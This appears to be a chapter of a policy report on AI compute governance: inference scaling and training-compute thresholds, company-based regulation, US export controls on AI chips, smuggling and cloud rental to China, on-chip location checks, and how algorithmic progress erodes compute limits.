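Compute can now make a model more capable after training as well as during it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers and does better when it has more time. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, distinguishes between using this extra inference compute at deployment, to serve users, and using it during training, to help build the next model.

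For deployment, Ord suggests a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective compute = pretraining compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and users then give it 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one that took 10^27 FLOP to train. Its training compute would be well below every threshold now in law, even though it performs like a model above all of them. Counting inference towards the threshold would be awkward, because whether a model crossed it would depend on how long each user let it think. Ord tentatively suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning.

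Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested this worry on benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. The work was done during a MIRI fellowship, with one of the treaty's authors as mentor. To score 70 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million inference tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. The paper gives the ratio as 10^1.4, or about 25, though the token counts give 14. Both are below the 27 implied by Ord's rule, so the data suggest that inference can replace training at least as well as he assumed.

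Extra reasoning can substitute for training compute only up to a point. In every half-year of data, scores level off or fall beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute score higher at any given inference budget. Extra reasoning also helps small models least on the hardest tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, and on a test of scientific programming it gained five times as much from each extra token. On current evidence, extra reasoning therefore looks unlikely to lift a model from 10^24 to the equivalent of 10^27, but a smaller jump is quite possible, and the number of tokens that models can benefit from has generally been rising. A regulator could allow for this by setting the threshold somewhat lower than training compute alone would suggest.

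Inference during training is harder to assess. A developer can let a model use a lot of compute to reason, keep its best answers, and train the next model to produce them directly. DeepMind used this approach for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. A search program used a network's suggested moves to look many moves ahead, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search chose. The improved network made the search better, and the cycle repeated.

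If developers use such data to train larger models, training compute grows and the thresholds work as before. If they keep improving a model of the same size, its abilities can rise while the compute for each new version barely changes. Whether such a model crosses a threshold depends on which compute is counted. The EU's recital includes compute used to generate synthetic data. Heim and Koessler prefer to count only pretraining, which was reasonable in 2024 but would leave out most of the compute used in this process. Ruiloba Portilla can't observe whether laboratories repeatedly improve models this way, but finds that the conditions for it exist. Models are getting smaller relative to the size that older scaling laws would recommend, and the cost of reaching a given score on a common index of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 per year.

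Ord wrote when pretraining seemed to be stalling. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, so pretraining, the stage that compute thresholds measure best, is still producing large gains. But loss figures don't show how much of the gain came from compute and how much from better methods.

Longer reasoning is one of several ways to improve a model after its developer has finished work on it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call these "non-model gains" in *Position* and describe three kinds. The first is inference gain. A new way of combining its answers, for example, let an open model with only 4 billion parameters match OpenAI's o3-mini. Systems gain comes from the software around a model. Google's Big Sleep, for instance, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and the model found a previously unknown security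 flaw. Asset gain comes from things the developer never had, such as classified data or unpublished research on pathogens.

Goemans and colleagues criticise any rule that relies on judging a model before release, so their argument also applies to the second half of Heim and Koessler's scheme. A compute threshold may correctly pick out a model for evaluation, but the evaluators may still miss what it can do once a hostile government has spent months building tools around it. Goemans and colleagues cite a group sponsored by the Chinese state that built a complex hacking system on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in autumn 2025.

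One objection is that the model is still the best place to intervene, because the most impressive systems depend on frontier models. Goemans and colleagues agree that rules for models remain necessary. But they worry that as freely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability by adding tools and inference compute, even if the best systems stay with the leading developers. They recommend that developers keep testing models after release, and that governments consider rules for cloud companies, AI agents and the businesses that build on models. A compute threshold can still identify which models to keep testing, but a single evaluation before release is not enough.

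### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the developer. Their sample law applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It would cover such a company whether it made progress through pretraining, reinforcement learning or a method not yet invented. Legislators would also need to update the law less, because the list of companies that can spend this much changes more slowly than the technology.

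A compute threshold can miss small but capable models such as o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released alongside o1. It beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, but training it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed the month o1-mini was released. A threshold based on company spending would have covered OpenAI and therefore everything it was building.

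Some dangers come from what a company does, not from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems. It might run hundreds of small models that are more dangerous together than one large model, or use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. A rule for companies can require good security and regular reports on these dangers. It also avoids the question of when an altered model counts as a new one, since the company can report major new capabilities at fixed intervals.

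The duties could range from publishing safety information to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict they should be.

California and New York already combine the two approaches. Compute determines whether a developer is covered, and revenue determines how heavy its duties are. Revenue is a worse test than research spending for a well-funded laboratory that has trained a frontier model but has little to sell yet. Such a laboratory would escape the heavier duties, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion research-spending test would cover it. They also discuss laws that would cover a company if it either trained a model above 10^26 FLOP or spent enough on research, which would make coverage harder to avoid.

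A company could try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat businesses under common control as one. With so few companies at the frontier, a sudden reorganisation would also be easy to spot. Goemans and colleagues raise other problems. Licensing requirements can protect established companies from competition, and internal safety procedures can turn into paperwork.

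The larger gap is below the frontier. If cheaper models become able to help someone make a biological weapon, many of their developers will spend far less than $1 billion. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model may spend a few hundred dollars and use too little compute to reach any threshold now in law. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They favour investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, because strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

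## Controls on chips and rented computing power

A compute threshold works only on developers under the jurisdiction of the government that sets it. A government can try to hold back developers in another country by stopping them from getting chips. The United States has used export controls to do this to China since October 2022, and these controls are the largest test so far of compute as a governance lever.

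### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Exporters need a licence from BIS to sell certain goods to certain buyers, and BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, while under "case-by-case review" an applicant has a real chance of approval.

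The October 2022 rule covered advanced AI chips and the means of making them. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* explains that the rule also stopped US companies from supplying items that manufacturers in China would use to build their own chipmaking equipment. A year later BIS tightened its controls on chipmaking machines and, according to Mondaq, blacklisted 13 more organisations for their work on chips and AI. Another rule followed in December 2024, and high-bandwidth memory now has its own entry on the control list. Companies outside the United States make most of these goods, so the controls also apply to foreign products that depend on American technology. TSMC, for example, would need an American licence to ship an advanced AI chip from Taiwan to Shanghai.

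BIS rates chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Multiplying by the length corrects for the fact that chips run faster on shorter numbers. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16 = 15,840.

Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on where the buyer is and who owns it. The strictest rules apply to BIS's country group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Iran and North Korea. Crowell's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) indicates that the requirement covers companies headquartered in these countries wherever they operate. A sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needs a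 licence, just as a sale to its head office in Beijing does.

The rules have changed direction several times since January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China could buy none. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the caps as an admission that BIS couldn't watch every buyer, and as a way to leave fewer spare chips that could end up in China. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. That September, BIS issued an "Affiliates Rule" to extend its blacklist to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. BIS suspended that rule for a year in November, after trade talks in which China suspended its own limits on rare earth exports, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for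 One Year, Effective November 10*.

In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls on chips themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits. The exporter must show that the sales won't delay American customers' orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

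The looser policy applies only to chips sent from the United States to China. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities elsewhere, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one it owned in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the change as a shift from keeping the chips out of China to managing China's access to them.

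### Smuggling

Smuggling can start with an ordinary sale. For example, a company in Malaysia orders servers for a data centre there, and the manufacturer ships them from Taiwan. The buyer, or a shell company behind it, then sends them on to China under a false declaration, while the manufacturer's records still show a sale to Malaysia.

Trade statistics can expose such shipments, because Taiwan records where it sends goods while China records where they were made. If a server travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of that gap could be legitimate trade, since it includes ordinary servers that China is allowed to buy.

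The prices are better evidence. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers, and the average rose steeply in 2026. Licensed H200s are unlikely to explain this, because the January policy covers only direct exports from the United States. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the trade was worth about $11 billion or more in 2026.

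Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimate that over 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At the power draw of the H100 servers described earlier, that is about 1.2 million H100s, or 8 per cent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that companies worldwide had sold by January 2026. SemiAnalysis keeps many of its sources private, so outsiders can't check the total. But even half that amount would suggest smuggling on a far larger scale than a few people carrying chips in their luggage.

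### Renting

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without moving them. A data-centre operator in Malaysia buys the chips legally, and a Chinese developer pays it for computing time. The developer logs in over the internet, trains a model and downloads the weights.

This was legal because BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). Both opinions came years before the AI chip controls. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that found giant Malaysian data centres had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies. He argues that the US government largely chose this arrangement.

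Officials looked more closely at Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips abroad after Kimi K3, a Chinese model, drew attention to the practice. By August 2026 BIS was mapping how these rentals worked, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over cloud access, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

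### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the subject of the best-known investigation into chip diversion. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) sets out the timeline. Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2023. US authorities began investigating it in 2024 over possible export violations, and Singapore has been investigating since February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases. In June 2025, officials from both countries visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. Megaspeed says she left that August.

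Megaspeed did business with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies could legally rent chips at the time, so the payment alone is not evidence of smuggling.

Whether Megaspeed sent chips to China is disputed. No authority has found that it did, and the company says its business is lawful. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion of deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the accusation groundless, and Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage.

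The case became a political scandal in November 2026. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List. Companies on the list need a licence to receive American goods and rarely get one. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex an error and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

BIS can blacklist a company for a significant risk of diversion, without proving that diversion occurred. It still took about two years. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) cites reports that the department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Governments also cooperated poorly. Singapore said in November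 that it had received only "limited" help from the United States despite repeated requests.

Trade diplomacy may have slowed enforcement in cases besides Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the department had added nobody to the list since October 2025. To avoid raising tensions with Beijing, it had held off listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks.

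### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule on remote access on 19 November, effective the same day. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

The rule regulates both the chips a data centre receives and how it uses them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant compute" to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12,000,000, which is about 760 H100s or H200s.

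Developers can still do serious work within that limit. At 30 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s perform about 2 × 10^22 operations a day. That is enough to train a model like K2-Horizon's largest in three and a half months, but pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take more than 16 months. A Chinese developer could try to rent smaller blocks in several places, but the rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as a unit, and a large training run needs that kind of connection. Scattered blocks would be more useful for running finished models.

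The rule also applies when a data centre changes its use. An operator who buys chips for Malaysian banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer needs a licence at that point, even if someone else imported them.

Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the final user is, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Buyers and users headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. Another exception covers commercial "recommender" systems, which choose the videos or products an app shows.

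The rule also addresses chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make. BIS presumes that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip, and factories have fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer is not on an approved list.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The threat is powerful for an operator that plans to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips, but much less so for one that already has enough chips to fulfil a long contract.

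Several weaknesses remain. The test depends on what the seller or operator knows, so a Chinese customer has a reason to conceal its role by using companies with other owners. The rule requires careful checks on direct and indirect ownership, but American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* points out that officials can't track AI chips effectively at scale and that buyers can work through affiliates and intermediaries. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The law is also uncertain, because BIS had held for years that cloud access was not an export, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about past rentals "contestable". The Remote Access Security Act would give the policy a firmer legal basis.

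The early commercial effects have still been large. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks paused loans for related projects, and that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese developers may train models at home and run them on chips abroad, which fits the 760-chip limit.

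### Checks built into chips

A location check could show where a chip is now, whereas paperwork shows only where the buyer promised to put it. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in a data centre in China.

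A slow reply proves much less, because a poor connection can make a nearby chip look distant. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet. Officials would need to treat prolonged silence as grounds for inspection and accept false alarms from private networks and broken machines. If someone extracted the secret key, a computer in Malaysia could reply in place of a chip in China. Even a perfect location check would miss rentals, because the rented chip would really be in Malaysia.

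A stricter design would let a chip run only with a licence that expires after a fixed amount of use. The chip would then stop working unless its owner obtained a new licence, signed with the manufacturer's or a regulator's key. This could make smuggled chips useless within months. It would also create the remote off-switch that worries critics of compute governance, and an attacker who stole the signing key could unlock every chip.

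Location checks are much closer to practical use than expiring licences or the limits on chip-to-chip communication described earlier, because they can run as software on recent chips. Nvidia had built a version by late 2025, as an option for customers. An optional check helps honest operators keep track of their machines, but smugglers would leave it off.

Congress is considering whether to make tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on export-controlled AI chips. ABC News reports that one pending Senate proposal would have the Commerce Department track chips, while others would let Congress review licences for China and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. Tracking could make American chips harder to sell, since a foreign government may not want its data centres to report to a server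 abroad. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible tracking and shutdown features in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had such features.

### The compute gap between the United States and China

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2024, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. It also estimates that the controls make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, so the same budget buys them about five-eighths as much. Electricity is not China's main constraint. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge that China leads in energy, while the United States and its allies dominate chips and cloud computing.

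Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, modelled how the gap could change by 2030. It compared the total compute installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Under a "transactional" policy, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through the large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, it blocks unlicensed remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium modelled two outcomes for each policy, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

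| US compute as a multiple of Chinese compute | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 7x (peak) | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Strict enforcement makes the most difference if Chinese production disappoints, when the 2030 gap would be 17x instead of 5x under the transactional policy. If production goes well, strict enforcement would make the gap only about two-thirds larger. Rhodium Group's 12x estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it is based on the assumption that the United States can stop smuggling and hidden rentals, which it has so far failed to do. The transactional policy needs enforcement too, because Chinese companies have little reason to use a supervised American cloud if they can rent the same chips elsewhere without supervision.

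Rhodium Group does not expect the United States to adopt either policy in its pure form. Rivalry among the president's advisers and fear of Chinese retaliation could keep it from committing to either, while Beijing continues to build its own industry.

The value of a wide compute lead in 2027 depends on what the United States does with it. Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls think AI may soon automate much of AI research, and that the lead matters most in the months before that happens. Anthropic also wants limits on the speed of frontier development, and argues that the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too. On this view, export controls could give the United States time for safety work as well as a competitive advantage. Jensen Huang and others see automated research as a normal step in AI development, which would make a temporary lead much less valuable.

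### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Opponents argue that the controls defeat their own purpose. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* contends that they bought some time but forced Chinese companies to develop their own technology, which helped create an industry that American policy can't influence. Jensen Huang similarly argues for selling to China because Chinese developers who rely on American chips are easier to influence than those who have learned to do without them. His company, Nvidia, would earn a great deal from those sales, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

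Chinese production is still far behind. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, the computing power Huawei produces would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving and its sales are growing. The shipment figures for the last quarter of 2025 are consistent with this, with Huawei at about 4.5 per cent of Nvidia. David Feith, in a piece for the Hudson Institute, gives a larger gap for 2026. He compares production equivalent to about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips with 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, or roughly 1 to 2 per cent. Both sources favour tight controls, but their estimates of Huawei's relative output would have to be several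 times too low for Huawei to be close.

These figures don't show whether Huawei would have made even fewer chips without the controls. A protected home market gives it customers and money for new factories. In the short run, though, supply limits Huawei's sales more than demand does. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described a shortage of advanced chips, so Huawei can probably sell whatever it makes, and extra customers don't increase its production capacity. The controls on equipment and memory restrict production directly. The self-reliance argument is therefore stronger against bans on finished chips than against limits on the tools for making them.

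It also assumes that Beijing would accept dependence if Washington offered it. Rhodium Group finds that Beijing is trying to do without American chips to build up its own industry, and expects this effort to continue whichever policy the United States chooses. H200 sales may slow the effort a little, but they give Chinese developers more compute in the years before domestic chips are ready.

If the opponents are right and strict enforcement pushes China from weak chip production to strong, Rhodium Group's scenarios suggest that the US lead in 2030 would be 5x, the same as under a transactional policy with weak Chinese production. The United States would still have had a much larger lead in 2027, but after 2030 it would face a Chinese chip industry that no longer needed American suppliers.

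## How better algorithms weaken compute controls

Export controls limit chips, and compute thresholds limit the number of operations, but governments care about what developers can build with them. Better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same chips and operations, so a fixed limit becomes looser each year. How fast it loosens depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which outsiders have to estimate because developers rarely publish the experiments that would reveal it.

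### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The usual method starts with a collection of models whose training compute, release date and test results are public. Researchers fit a scaling law to the collection and add a term for the date. In simplified form,

L = E + A × (C × g^t)^(−α),

where L is loss, C is training compute, t is the number of years since the base year and g is the yearly gain in efficiency. E, A and α are constants, as in the ordinary scaling law. The term g^t treats each passing year as if it had multiplied the developer's compute. Two models reach the same loss when C × g^t is the same for both, so a model from one year later needs only 1/g of the compute. The method also works with benchmark scores in place of loss.

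Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a fuller version to more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months (95 per cent interval 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3). They also found that growth in compute contributed more to progress over the period than better algorithms did.

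The date term captures everything that changed over time, including the quality of training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effect of better data from that of better recipes for building models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe and a public collection of text, trained models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

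That is near the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, but these models were tiny, trained with a millionth of the EU's compute threshold. Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text along with the good. They also think that counting saved operations understates the value of better recipes. Many of the innovations kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that barely shows up in a small experiment.

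Developers can measure their own progress more directly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the likely calculation with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Using the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, it calculates that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the gain is 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside the companies come from calculations like this. Tenfold could therefore serve as a fast case, though it has much weaker support than threefold.

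Most of these estimates cover pretraining and leave out improvements made afterwards. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have. A gain of that size on one task equals more than six years of algorithmic progress at a threefold improvement per year.

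### Gains that appear only at large scale

A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress implies that everyone benefits equally from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in the 2025 paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which defines the gain from a new method as a function of compute. They started from an estimate, based on Ho and colleagues' work, that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and tried to trace that improvement to particular inventions. In small experiments, the best-known inventions accounted for less than a factor of 10. Others described in the literature added less than another factor of 10, leaving most of the improvement unexplained.

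The main explanation turned out to be the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and an older design, the LSTM, at several sizes, and found that the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Its advantage is therefore small in small runs but becomes very large as runs grow. When they extrapolated to the largest runs of 2023, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

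A small difference in slope can produce this effect. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−0.05) with an old design and as C^(−0.06) with a new one. To match the new design at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(0.06/0.05), or C^1.2, so the gain f(C) grows as C^0.2. The gain is therefore 10^1.2, or about 16, times larger for a run of 10^25 FLOP than for one of 10^19.

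This is fairly good news for compute controls, because a university laboratory or criminal group that trains its own small models gains much less from algorithmic progress than the average figures suggest. The disadvantage is smaller for a large company that export controls have cut to a tenth of its rivals' compute. With the same slopes, its gain is smaller than theirs by a factor of only 1.6. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also benefits from methods that work only at large scale, without paying for a large training run.

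Scale also affects how fast a developer would improve under a compute cap. In Davidson's example, the company could train a model with its 2026 methods but only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 amount. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the efficiency gain is 2.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold, because some of the new methods' value depended on the larger run. Davidson is asking whether AI-led research could accelerate while compute stays fixed, but the correction applies equally to a developer under a treaty limit. He expects the correction to be small in practice, since companies probably measure their progress every few months and their compute grows little between measurements.

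It is uncertain how much scale will matter in future. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from many of the other innovations they tested depended little on scale, so their result rests heavily on one design change, the transformer. If the next decade brings many modest improvements but nothing comparable to the transformer, small developers may benefit almost as much as large ones.

### What OpenAI's loss record can show

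OpenAI's record of its own pretraining, which Pachocki published in November 2026, is the most recent evidence from a leading developer. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company kept out of their training.

The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. Until early 2026 it fell by 0.022 a year, which means that the typical probability on the correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year. At the later rate of 0.156 a year, that probability rises by about 17 per cent a year.

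Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, found the change of pace by fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Under an ordinary scaling law, progress would slow if compute grew steadily, because each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed share of a shrinking remainder. If the law still holds, effective compute must have grown much faster. For the slope to become seven times as steep, the yearly growth factor must be raised to roughly the seventh power, so growth of 1.5-fold a year would become about 17-fold, and a yearly doubling would become 128-fold.

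The improvement could come from better algorithms or from much more hardware. OpenAI's chart plots it against the date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute instead. For example, GPT-4.5 and the later GPT-5.5 have similar losses, according to Mowshowitz, although GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model. If GPT-5.5 took a tenth of the compute GPT-4.5 did, that would be strong evidence of better algorithms. If it took the same amount, the newer algorithms would have added nothing to pretraining. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to tell which is true.

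In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues for a fairly ordinary explanation, noting that OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the methods it had saved up, and then used compute it already had for several larger runs. The old slope would be unusually flat and the new one unusually steep, so neither would be a good basis for forecasting. This seems at least as plausible as a sudden sevenfold acceleration in research, although both could have happened.

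The measurements may also be misleading. OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small, and Mowshowitz says the chart may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, partly because newer models train on more code. Ivanov offers some evidence against this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Across the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material were strongly correlated.

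A regulator needs to know whether OpenAI's progress came mostly from larger training runs or from better algorithms. Larger runs would have moved its models further above the compute thresholds, and a rival without chips could not follow. Better algorithms would let anyone who learned them reach the same loss with much less compute, which would mean that existing limits are already less effective.

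### How long a limit lasts

The erosion is easy to calculate for any given rate. If a capability takes C₀ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes C₀ ÷ g^t. The time until it takes only C₁ is

t = log(C₀ ÷ C₁) ÷ log(g).

The table shows how long it will take for a capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP to need only each of the smaller amounts. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, it will reach 10^25 FLOP in log(10) ÷ log(3), or about 2.1 years.

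| Yearly fall in required compute | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han's small models) | 3.6 years | 7.2 years | 10.8 years |
| 3-fold (close to Ho and colleagues) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold (rumoured) | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |

If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, in about four years developers will be able to match a model that only just qualifies as a frontier model in California today while staying under the 10^24 FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty. The clusters of 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored can perform about 1.5 × 10^23 operations in a year at 30 per cent of peak speed. After about six years of threefold annual progress, or less than three years of tenfold, such a cluster could train an equally capable model in one year. The dates for the cluster are probably too early, because the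 gains shrink as training runs get smaller.

A cap could still provide a useful delay. Six years is long enough to replace insecure software or stockpile protective equipment. But at the tenfold annual rate, if a legislature took a year to revise its threshold, the new figure would already be ten times too high when the legislature adopted it.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Better algorithms also help the developers who already have the most compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of both sides. Money buys operations at a rate that depends on hardware prices, and algorithms turn operations into performance. If i is the investment, f_h the hardware's price performance and f_a the algorithmic efficiency, then performance is

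p = f_a(f_h(i)).

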